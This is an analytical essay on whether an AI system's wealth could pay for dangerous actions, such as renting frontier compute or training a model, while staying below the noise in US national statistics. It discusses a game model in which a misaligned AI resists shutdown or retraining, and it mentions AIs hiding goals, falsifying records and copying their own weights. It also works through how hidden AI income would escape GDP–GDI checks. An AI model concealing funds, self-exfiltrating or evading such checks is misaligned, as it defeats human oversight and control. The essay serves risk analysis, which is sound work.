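# What dangerous AI actions cost, compared with the errors in national economic statistics

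## Why compare the price of an action with an error in the statistics?

National accounts are a country's official record of total output, income and spending. Statisticians measure total output in two ways. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the spending on it, and gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the incomes that people and firms earn from it. The two should be equal, but they rarely agree because they draw on different data. In the United States, the gap between them, called the statistical discrepancy, is often tens of billions of dollars a year or more. Errors of this kind set a noise floor, and nobody looking at the totals can tell a change well below it apart from error.

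The comparison matters for AI safety because some legal scholars and philosophers want AI systems to own property. An AI system with its own wealth could pay for things that are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as large amounts of computing power, staff, political influence or the means to make biological weapons. If these cost much less than the error in national statistics, the system might pay for them with wealth too small to show up in any national total. Comparing the prices with the errors helps show how serious that risk is.

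For now this wealth is hypothetical, at least in law, because AI systems are themselves property and cannot own any. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a November proposal for registering AI agents, treats each agent as a valuable asset with an owner or controller who answers for it. Britain's recent statutes on digital assets, passed for England and Wales in 2025 and for Scotland in 2026, settle how people can own digital things but do not address whether digital things can own property. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), also from November, examines how US law would treat AI persons but discusses them only as a future possibility. In practice, according to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent without a sponsoring legal entity cannot use ordinary financial services or make binding agreements, and one that operates through a shell company or trust still depends on human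 directors or beneficiaries.

### The case for AI economic rights

AI economic rights are proposed legal rights for AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue. The most developed argument for them is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston and a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They think the rights would make people safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve kindness.

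They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans without supervision. They expect such a system to be at least partly misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not want. Its owner then has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it, since a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system has an equally strong incentive to prevent this. Because police and governments would back the owner, the system's conflict with its owner would become a conflict with people in general.

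Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently stopping people from getting in its way. The payoffs below list the human result first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

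The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters. If the other side attacks, attacking back yields 1,000 and ignoring yields nothing. If the other side ignores, attacking yields 5,000 and ignoring yields 3,000. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

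The obvious remedies fail in the model. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A non-aggression treaty is unenforceable, because a serious breach would leave no court to hear the case or nobody to bring it. A legal right not to be switched off would burden humans without benefiting them, so an AI would have good reason to doubt that the right would last.

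Small trades are different because an ordinary court can enforce them, and both sides gain. For example, people might give an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine design. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each party, and the parties can repeat it for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack, so a patient player would rather keep trading.

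More rounds of trade may not be enough if the players discount the future, though Salib and Goldstein, who leave discounting out, remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A player who trades daily can meet that condition while discounting the future by almost 20% a year, but one who trades once a year has to be extraordinarily patient. So much depends on how large and frequent the trades are compared with what an attack could seize, and the model does not settle this. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early would signal peaceful intentions and steer both sides towards the better result.

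Property rights matter because a trader who cannot keep the proceeds has no reason to trade. They also give an AI something the law can take away. Salib and Goldstein write that AIs without rights "have nothing to lose". If an AI had rights, it could be fined, ordered to pay damages or excluded from markets, much as a corporation can.

### Replies to the argument

The scheme depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour would cost her $500 in fees. A very capable AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein concede that this could fail, for instance if AIs ran short of an input that humans need to survive, such as energy. When a reader of *AI Rights for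 Human Safety* on the forum LessWrong asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything, the reply also depended on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect people to keep earning, but it doesn't limit how much AIs would accumulate.

*The case for AI property rights*, a blog post by guive last edited in January 2026, makes a version of the case that doesn't depend on human labour. It argues that AIs that own property would want ownership in general to stay secure. The other 49 US states could overpower Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but according to the post, they don't mainly because everyone's property would then look unsafe. AIs that robbed humans would likewise have to worry about being robbed themselves. The post acknowledges that a single dominant AI would have no one to fear, and that AIs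 that coordinated almost perfectly would not need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. AIs might also settle on a rule that protects only property owned by AIs.

Others oppose AI rights outright. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, who worry that rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that corporate-style rights avoid this problem, because a state can dissolve the corporations it creates. This seems legally correct, but a state can only dissolve an owner it has identified and has some reason to act against.

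### Property as a source of power

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the risk that their proposal would backfire. An AI with money could buy data and computing power to make itself more capable, and it could also buy weapons or influence. They divide AI systems into those too weak to threaten people, those so strong that no incentive would restrain them, and a wide middle range where rights could make a difference. In their view, rights increase the danger if an AI in the middle range uses its earnings to become so powerful that it neither fears conflict with humans nor gains from trading with them.

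They think this unlikely enough that rights reduce risk on balance, partly because a moderately capable AI without rights would, in their model, attack anyway. For weak systems, they say that the extra resources "would make little difference". That claim is partly about prices, which their model doesn't include. They also note that a reasonably capable AI could gather resources without any rights, by persuading people to help it or by making promises. An AI might therefore control money that legally belongs to someone else, and that money would buy the same things.

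Advocates of AI economic rights disagree about which purchases AIs should be barred from making. Salib and Goldstein suggest prohibiting AIs from investing in political influence or weapons. *Personhood for Digital Minds is Good*, a LessWrong post that supports giving AIs market rights but not voting rights, finds lobbying by AIs acceptable, mainly because corporations are already allowed to lobby.

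### Proposed limits on AI wealth

A wealth cap is a legal limit on how much an AI system may own. Few people have proposed one, and the most similar proposals mostly restrict something else.

Salib and Goldstein sketch duties concerning what an AI does with its money. An AI could not buy influence or weapons, and it could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight. It might also have to log its use of computing power and disclose information to regulators. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI towards becoming ungovernable, since often there would be no immediate harm to measure. There would be no limit on the wealth of an AI that followed these rules.

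*How to Count AIs* (2026) comes closer. It proposes the "A-corp", a company with human owners through which AI agents would hold property and make contracts. In a short list of political options, it mentions that voters might choose to impose licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, but it gives no figure. The article says more about limits on individual agents. A public registry could record, for example, that an agent may commit its A-corp to obligations of up to $10,000, and a transaction above the limit would fail like a payment on an overdrawn card. This limits an agent's authority to spend, but not the size of the company behind it. The article would deal with large accumulations of wealth through tax and redistribution.

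Other proposals limit the rights themselves. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* describes a scheme that would give an AI fewer legal rights as it became more autonomous. An Ohio bill, HB 469, would go further and bar AI systems from owning any property (Manning, 2025), in effect capping their wealth at zero. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues against such bans on grounds much like Salib and Goldstein's, that an agent with goals can respond to rewards and penalties.

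Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, favour a capitalization requirement for agents whose conduct no maker or user is clearly responsible for. This would set a minimum on an agent's wealth, whereas a wealth cap would set a maximum. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, objects that such a requirement works only on agents that depend on lawful infrastructure. A wealth cap would have the same weakness.

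### National statistics as a check

A limit deters only if someone is likely to notice a breach. An AI deciding whether to exceed a wealth cap would weigh the benefit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is close to zero, a severe penalty deters hardly better than a mild one. Breaches of a wealth cap are also unusually likely to go unreported because, unlike a theft, they may not yet have harmed anyone who would complain.

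We can't rely on AI agents, their records or their trading partners to show how much money the agents have. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that, without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify the record of what they have done. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that an AI which faces modification or deletion for revealing its goals has an incentive to hide them. The same would probably apply to its money. Trading partners may not help either, since *How to Count AIs* points out that some want anonymity for themselves and others prefer not to ask. It is also hard to decide whose wealth to add up, because AI agents can copy themselves and split. A wealth limit per AI therefore means little until the law can say where one AI ends and the next begins.

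National accounts seem to avoid these problems. They cover the whole economy and do not rely on the AI to report its own affairs. They add up all spending and income regardless of who is behind it, so nobody has to count AIs. An AI might conceal what it earns, but it would still have to buy from sellers who report their sales, so a large enough sum should show up in the totals. None of the proposals above relies on this check. It comes to mind because governments already publish the figures, and because it is natural to assume that a dangerous amount of money would be easy to notice.

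A stock is wealth held at one moment, and a flow is money earned or spent over a period. An AI system's $2 billion in cash and computer chips on 31 December would be a stock, and the $300 million it earned that year from writing software would be a flow. GDP and GDI measure flows, but a wealth cap limits a stock, and a large stock can build up from modest flows. An AI that saved $1 billion a year would have $10 billion after a decade, before any investment returns.

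The argument to be tested has three steps:

1. Some dangerous actions cost far less than the errors in national accounts.
2. Sums that small do not show in those accounts.
3. Therefore wealth that never shows in the accounts could pay for danger.

The first step can be checked by looking up prices, and the answer may well differ between actions such as renting chips and swaying an election. The second step concerns only the published totals, and a bank or a tax office may see a payment that is too small to notice in GDP. The conclusion is that the money could be enough to pay for the action, but a lack of money may not be the main obstacle. The conclusion does not depend on any change in the law, since an AI that controls funds through a willing person or a company can pay the same prices as one that owns them.

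## How large are the errors in national accounts?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the US national accounts. Before its annual update of September 2026, BEA put gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025 at $30.8 trillion and gross domestic income (GDI) about $230 billion lower, according to *2025, Table 1.7.5. Relation of Gross Domestic Product, Gross National Product* in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. GDP and GDI should be equal, so at least one of the figures was wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the accounts.

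### How BEA arrives at two totals

GDP is total spending by consumers, businesses and governments on finished goods and services, plus exports and minus imports. GDI is the total of wages, profits, interest and rents, plus taxes on production less subsidies and an allowance for the wearing out of buildings and equipment. The two totals should match because every dollar spent on a finished product becomes income for those who made it. If a shop sells an American-made bicycle for $500, spending rises by $500, and the wages, profits and taxes at the shop, the factory and their American suppliers also add up to $500.

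BEA can't observe most of these payments, so it relies on data that other agencies collect. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists the main annual sources. The spending figures depend heavily on Census Bureau surveys of retailers, wholesalers, manufacturers and service firms. The business income figures depend more on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tabulations of tax returns from corporations, partnerships and sole proprietors.

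Each source has its own errors. Some firms answer surveys late or not at all. Tax returns use the tax code's definition of profit, which differs from the one in the accounts, and filers have a reason to underreport. BEA corrects for these problems and even adds an allowance for income that taxpayers hide, but the corrections are also estimates. Corporate profits were $4.1 trillion in 2025, so even a 1% error in that item alone would be $41 billion.

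The better data also arrive late. The September 2026 update added tax returns for 2023, but the IRS had not yet tabulated those for 2024, even in preliminary form. Income estimates for 2024 and 2025 therefore still rely on older returns and less complete sources, and will probably change again. On the spending side, the Census Bureau recently merged several annual surveys into one, and the detail that BEA needed from the 2023 round came too late for the 2025 update.

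The statistical discrepancy is GDP minus GDI, so it is positive when recorded spending exceeds recorded income. BEA lists it on its own line between the output and income totals so that the table adds up, and does not assign it to any particular item. Because neither measure is clearly the right one, BEA also publishes the average of the two.

### The gap since 2021

Between 2021 and 2025, the US gap ranged from almost nothing to more than $300 billion. The percentages in the table come from FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP*, as of April 2026. The last column shows the Federal Reserve's version from June 2025, also on FRED. The dollar figures for 2021 to 2023 in the third column are approximate. Each is the percentage multiplied by that year's GDP, which was about $24 trillion in 2021, $26 trillion in 2022 and $28 trillion in 2023.

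| Year | Share of GDP (April 2026) | In dollars (spring 2026) | In dollars (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.2% | about $50 billion | $2 billion |
| 2022 | 0.0% | under $15 billion | −$76 billion |
| 2023 | 1.2% | about $340 billion | $245 billion |
| 2024 | 1.0% | $296 billion | $192 billion |
| 2025 | 0.7% | $230 billion | no figure yet |

The zero for 2022 is a little misleading. In the June 2025 figures, recorded income for that year exceeded recorded spending by $76 billion. By April 2026, revisions had brought the two totals into almost exact agreement. Agreement can also be partly luck, since an overestimate of profits might match an overestimate of consumer spending.

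BEA could revise all five years again on 30 September 2026, in an annual update covering the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026 (*Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, 2026). The gap between GDP and gross domestic income (GDI) has probably changed little since then. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that, after inflation, GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, while GDI grew at 2.3% and 4.4%. Two quarters of GDI growing 0.1 percentage points faster would narrow the gap by about 0.05% of GDP, or some $15 billion.

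### How far revisions move the figures

BEA publishes its first estimate for a quarter less than a month after the quarter ends. Much of the data does not exist by then, so its staff fill the gaps with estimates and replace them as reports come in. Second and third estimates normally follow at roughly monthly intervals, and BEA then revises the figures in annual updates and a larger overhaul every five years. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, describes this as a trade-off between completeness and timeliness.

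On 25 November 2026, BEA raised its first estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. President Trump called the difference a "massive, and purposeful, error" and demanded an investigation. The economist Wolfers checked records back to 1965 and found changes at least this large in 32 of 239 quarters, about 13%. The average revision between the first and second estimates, ignoring direction, is 0.47 percentage points, according to BEA figures in Econbrowser's *Trump on Economic Statistics* (2026).

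These percentages are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth, before adjusting for inflation, from 5.6% to 6.2%. In an economy the size of America's in 2025, that adds about $45 billion to GDP at an annual rate, or $11 billion to the quarter's own output. An average revision of 0.47 points is about $36 billion at an annual rate. The estimates differ only because BEA has another month's data for the second one.

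Income figures change about as much. BEA estimated in August that GDI grew 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), released with the September update, raised that to 2.6%, and the estimate fell to 2.3% in November. Figures can also change long after a quarter ends. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) put GDP growth for that quarter at 4.4% in January 2026. By November the estimate had fallen to 3.9%, according to ALFRED, a companion database to FRED that keeps old versions of each series.

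The discrepancy is the difference between two numbers that are both revised, so it can change even more than either of them. For the third quarter of 2025, it was about 1.25% of GDP in the version on FRED in January 2026 and 1.0% in the April version, a difference of nearly $80 billion at an annual rate. The figure for the second quarter changed far more. In September 2025, FRED showed a discrepancy of −$30 billion, meaning that recorded income exceeded recorded spending. By March 2026, the Federal Reserve's figure on FRED was +$241 billion. This change of $271 billion, also at an annual rate, is larger than the whole discrepancy for 2025. Anyone using that quarter's discrepancy to look for hidden income would have seen recorded income go from slightly above recorded spending to far below it within six months.

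### Errors in international transactions

BEA's accounts of U.S. transactions with the rest of the world contain a similar gap. A country that pays foreigners more than it receives from them must borrow or sell assets to cover the difference. The current account covers trade, investment income and transfers such as gifts, a much smaller capital account covers a few unusual items, and the financial account records the borrowing and asset sales. If every entry were right, net borrowing in the financial account would equal the combined deficit in the other two.

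BEA's *2026 Annual Update of the U.S. International Economic Accounts* (2026) reports a combined deficit of $1,176.0 billion on the current and capital accounts in 2025, and net borrowing of $1,302.6 billion on the financial account. The discrepancy was −$126.6 billion, meaning the country appeared to borrow that much more than it needed to cover this deficit. BEA attributes such gaps to timing, omissions and seasonal effects, and adds that they can grow when markets or the economy change quickly.

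The same update revised the discrepancy for 2024 from +$53.2 billion to −$49.9 billion, a change of $103.1 billion. Nearly all of the change came from the financial account. BEA used new survey data to cut its estimate of US direct investment abroad (stakes large enough to give an investor a say in running a foreign business) from $322 billion to $219 billion. It also lowered its figure for transactions in financial derivatives by $46 billion. Smaller changes in the other direction partly offset these two cuts.

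Even old figures can change when methods change. In 2026, BEA improved its estimates of air fares and sea freight and applied the changes to past years. This was the main reason the discrepancy for each year from 1999 to 2018 changed by $11 billion to $23 billion.

Some of the omissions that BEA found involved large, lawful sums. Since 2021 the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency, has put nearly $2 billion into foreign companies and investment funds, but government statistics did not fully capture this money until the 2026 update. BEA also found that a Treasury survey of cross-border share dealing left out stock swaps, in which shareholders exchange their shares for shares in another company, usually during a merger. Nobody was hiding these transactions, but the agencies' forms did not fully cover them.

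BEA's table covers the 27 years from 1999 to 2025. The absolute value of the discrepancy averaged $66 billion over that period, with a median of $59 billion. It ranged from $12 billion in 2015 to $148 billion in 2019, and exceeded $50 billion in 16 of the 27 years.

The discrepancy was positive in 11 years and negative in 16, so much of it cancels when the signs are kept, and the average shrinks to about −$13 billion a year. Timing errors cancel in this way because a payment that one account records in December and another in January pushes the two years' discrepancies in opposite directions. Errors would not cancel if the statistics missed the same flow every year or used a faulty method of estimating freight costs.

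### A reference figure of $50 billion

Because these errors vary so much in size, a single round number makes it easier to compare prices with them, and $50 billion a year is a reasonable choice. That is lower than both the average and the median discrepancy in US international transactions. It is less than a quarter of the GDP–GDI gap for 2025 and about 0.16% of that year's GDP. It is also close to the amount by which one extra month of data changed the estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2026.

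The $50 billion figure is deliberately on the low side. A lower estimate of the noise makes any action look more expensive by comparison, so an action that costs a small fraction of $50 billion would cost an even smaller fraction of the actual GDP–GDI gap in most recent years. The gap for 2022, however, was well below $50 billion in the April 2026 figures.

It also suits only a very large economy. In a country with a GDP of $35 billion, roughly the size of Iceland's, a gap of 0.7% would be about $245 million. A payment of $1 billion is too small to notice in the American totals, but it would equal almost 3% of that country's GDP. An AI system's money would therefore be harder to detect in the statistics if the system earned and spent it in large economies or spread it over many small ones.

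National accounts can contain errors even when the published gap is zero. Britain's Office for National Statistics compares its measures of spending, income and production in detail and, once it has full data for a year, adjusts them until they agree. Its statisticians spread the original gap across the items where they think the errors lie, whereas BEA publishes the gap.

The current-account balances of all countries should add up to zero, because one country's exports are another's imports. In the International Monetary Fund's figures they add up to a surplus, and in some years the discrepancy has reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

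### Following $1 billion through the accounts

A discrepancy of $230 billion can arise without anybody hiding money. Suppose an AI handles customer enquiries for an American company and charges $1 billion for a year's work. The company sells $10 billion of products to households, pays $6 billion in wages and keeps $3 billion as profit. BEA records $10 billion of consumer spending but only $9 billion of income, because no tax return or payroll record contains the AI's fee. GDP therefore exceeds GDI by $1 billion.

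The AI then spends its $1 billion on servers from American manufacturers that report their sales. The purchase adds $1 billion to recorded investment and $1 billion to recorded income, as wages and profits at the manufacturers and their suppliers.

| | Recorded spending | Recorded income |
|---|---|---|
| The company's sales to households | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| The AI's purchase of servers | $1 billion | $1 billion |
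| Total | $11 billion | $10 billion |

The gap is still $1 billion, all of it from the unreported fee. The totals include the servers, but statisticians can't tell from a $1 billion increase in business investment who bought them.

If the AI instead does the same work through an ordinary company that files a tax return, the $1 billion appears as that company's profit, recorded income rises to $11 billion, and the gap disappears. The AI still controls the same money and the same servers. Complete and accurate accounts would therefore show no discrepancy even if an AI spent $1 billion, or $100 billion, through a lawful business.

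An omission also creates no gap between GDP and GDI if both leave out the same amount. For example, an AI might sell households $1 billion of advice directly, without the sales appearing in any survey or the income on any tax return. GDP and GDI would then both be $1 billion too low.

Hidden income can even make the accounts look more accurate, by narrowing the gap between recorded income and recorded spending. In the June 2025 figures for 2022, recorded income exceeded recorded spending by $76 billion. If another $1 billion of income had gone unreported that year, the gap would have been $75 billion. The discrepancy is what remains after many errors in both directions partly cancel out, and most of those errors concern people and firms with nothing to hide, so the $230 billion is not a sum that an investigator could find and seize.

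The $50 billion reference figure describes only how uncertain the national totals are, so it is not a strict limit on what anyone could detect. A much smaller sum might stand out in the figures for one industry or state, or in bank and tax office records of single transactions. Even a much larger sum might attract no attention if it passed through companies that reported everything.

GDP and GDI measure flows, so many ways of becoming rich barely affect them. If an AI bought $1 billion of shares and they tripled in value, it would be $2 billion richer, but neither GDP nor GDI would rise, because both exclude gains on assets. Theft and gifts only transfer existing money, which adds nothing to output. An AI could build up wealth in these ways without adding to the discrepancy between GDP and GDI, even if BEA made no mistakes.

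Statisticians publish separate estimates of stocks, but these also have weaknesses. For example, BEA estimates the market value of foreign-owned American businesses by scaling up their book values in line with share prices. Until 2026 it used the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It then found that the index's mix of industries had drifted away from the mix that foreigners owned, and it recalculated the values back to 2020.

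## What does it cost to rent frontier-scale compute?

Frontier-scale compute means enough AI chips to train or run models comparable to the leading laboratories' best. The cost of renting it varies more than a hundredfold depending on how developers use it. Running copies of an existing model costs the least. Training a new model usually costs more because a very large number of chips must work together for months. A leading laboratory's whole research programme costs far more still, because it includes a long series of experiments before the final training run.

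Renters usually pay by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI models run.) A rental costs:

Number of chips × hours × price per GPU-hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so a single chip at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year.

### Rental prices in late 2026

The standard benchmark is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still heavily used. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an index of hourly H100 rents. The index combines prices from large cloud companies, online marketplaces and neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) with surveys of contract prices. It fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026.

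Prices were similar in mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions with neoclouds and a median of $3.53 for 36 advertised offers. At $3 an hour, which is between the two, 10,000 chips for a year cost 10,000 × 8,760 × $3, or about $263 million, and 100,000 chips for 100 days (2,400 hours) cost $720 million. These sums are 0.5% and 1.4% of the $50 billion reference figure for errors in the national accounts.

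Other chips cost more. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the rental market, the going rate for Nvidia's H200 in late November was $6.53. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI and rents out many of its chips, was asking $10 to $12 for the newer Blackwell generation. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so the gap between $2.74 for the H100 and $6.53 for the H200 is probably due partly to differences between the price surveys. The table repeats the calculation at each price, using $11 for Blackwell.

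| | H100 at $3 | H200 at $6.53 | Blackwell at $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for a year | $263 million | $572 million | $964 million |
| 100,000 chips for 100 days | $720 million | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Chips that $50 billion rents for a year | 1.9 million | 870,000 | 520,000 |

Even the most expensive of these rentals costs about 5% of the reference figure. The Blackwell column also overstates the cost of a given amount of work, because each Blackwell chip does more than twice as much computation as an H100.

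The bottom row shows how much compute $50 billion would rent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million operating worldwide. At $3 an hour per H100, $50 billion would rent slightly more than that for a year.

The price also depends heavily on the length of the contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by the electrical power of the chips. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A megawatt supplies about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, going by the cluster sizes in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so the short contracts work out at about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year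 ones at $2.30 to $4.45. An AI system that needed chips quickly, or couldn't count on operating for five years, would pay something near the top of this range.

### Running copies of an existing model

An AI agent is a copy of a model that works through a task with little supervision. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that all the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. JPMorgan expects chip makers to ship about 50 million AI chips between 2025 and 2027, according to figures that Parekh cites. That works out to very roughly 0.7 to 3.4 agents per chip, so 10,000 chips might run 7,000 to 34,000 agents around the clock.

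That ratio is probably a little high, because the count leaves out chips shipped before 2025. H100s would also run fewer agents than newer chips, which have more memory. Still, a few hundred million dollars a year seems enough for a workforce of thousands.

Instead of renting chips, a customer can pay for a model's output by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI tools. At that rate, $263 million would buy more than 50 trillion tokens. But the company running the model can see what the customer asks it to do, so an AI trying to hide its activity would have more privacy if it rented the chips directly.

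Each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, so a fleet of agents can be spread across many data centres and rented from many providers.

### Falling prices for a fixed level of capability

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. At these rates, work that costs $1 million today would cost between about $1,100 and $111,000 in a year. The range is too wide to forecast any particular price, but even the slowest rate would cut the cost by almost 99% in two years.

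This decline doesn't require cheaper chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. According to Parekh, rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, rose 48% from late August to November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%.

Some of the fall in token prices may not last. Phillips attributes the fall partly to cheaper open-source models and partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which either company could end at any time. But chips have also become more productive. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

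Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy without paying for the research and training behind it. SemiAnalysis reports that use of the open models GLM and Kimi K2.5 soared in early 2026, and Epoch AI judges that models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind the leaders in quality. An AI that had copied its own weights out of its developer's computers would also have to pay only the running costs.

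The most efficient open models are also much cheaper to run. Epoch estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could support billions of agents using these models, or at least 20 per chip. At that rate, ten thousand chips could run at least 200,000 agents.

Meanwhile, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Which trend matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. Some uses of compute are threshold actions, which become possible once the buyer can meet a fixed cost, whatever others spend. For instance, if a model can write working malicious software, running it gets cheaper every year. Staying ahead of the best-funded laboratories is a contest action, because success depends on spending relative to rivals, and its cost has been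 rising.

### One training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the method. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Their benchmark chip can perform up to 989 trillion of these per second, the same as an H100, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training achieves 15% to 35% of the maximum. The cost is then:

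Total FLOP ÷ (989 trillion × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per GPU-hour

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, this takes 401 million GPU-hours, or 100,000 H100s for 167 days, and costs $1.2 billion at $3 per GPU-hour. At 15% utilisation, it takes 936 million GPU-hours and costs $2.8 billion. The cost is therefore 2.4% to 5.6% of the reference figure.

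The true cost may have been higher or lower. Part of a modern training run is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. This uses chips less efficiently, so the estimate may be too low for that part. But xAI trained Grok 4 in its own data centre, which may have cost less than renting. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates from cloud rents were about twice as high, on average, as estimates from the hardware's loss in value during the run plus the electricity it used. For an AI with no chips of its own, though, the rent is the more relevant price.

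Renting also avoids a far larger upfront payment. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy, but that buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Data centres have since grown much larger. A typical one-gigawatt centre needs $38 billion upfront, according to Epoch AI, and in October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figure at about $50 billion. An AI that had to build a data centre of that size would need wealth close to the reference figure, whereas one that rented could train a model for a few billion dollars.

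Models released since Grok 4 may well have cost more. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and if that continued, a run one year after Grok 4 would cost $6 billion to $14 billion at the same rent per H100. The upper part of that range looks too high, because newer chips do more work per dollar and even the largest laboratories have limited budgets. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. If it spent all of this on research, and final training runs took 10% to 23% of it, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, its final runs would cost $4 billion to $9 billion a year in total. A single run would cost less than that, which is still well below $50 billion but no longer a trivial share of it.

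### A laboratory's whole research programme

Before a laboratory commits thousands of chips to a final training run, it tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of the research budget goes to these preparations. For OpenAI, they drew on an earlier Epoch estimate. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research compute from documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models.

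| Company | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The price of a final run, the figure people usually quote, leaves out most of what it costs to develop a model. These estimates have wide margins of error, especially for MiniMax, where a single family of video models accounts for much of the uncertainty. But final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, and more than four times the estimate at OpenAI or Z.ai, to make up most of the company's research compute.

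Copying should therefore be much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can read what others publish, pick up rumours, study a rival's model or train on its output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's output, saying it extracted more than 13 million exchanges. A follower that skips failed experiments should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

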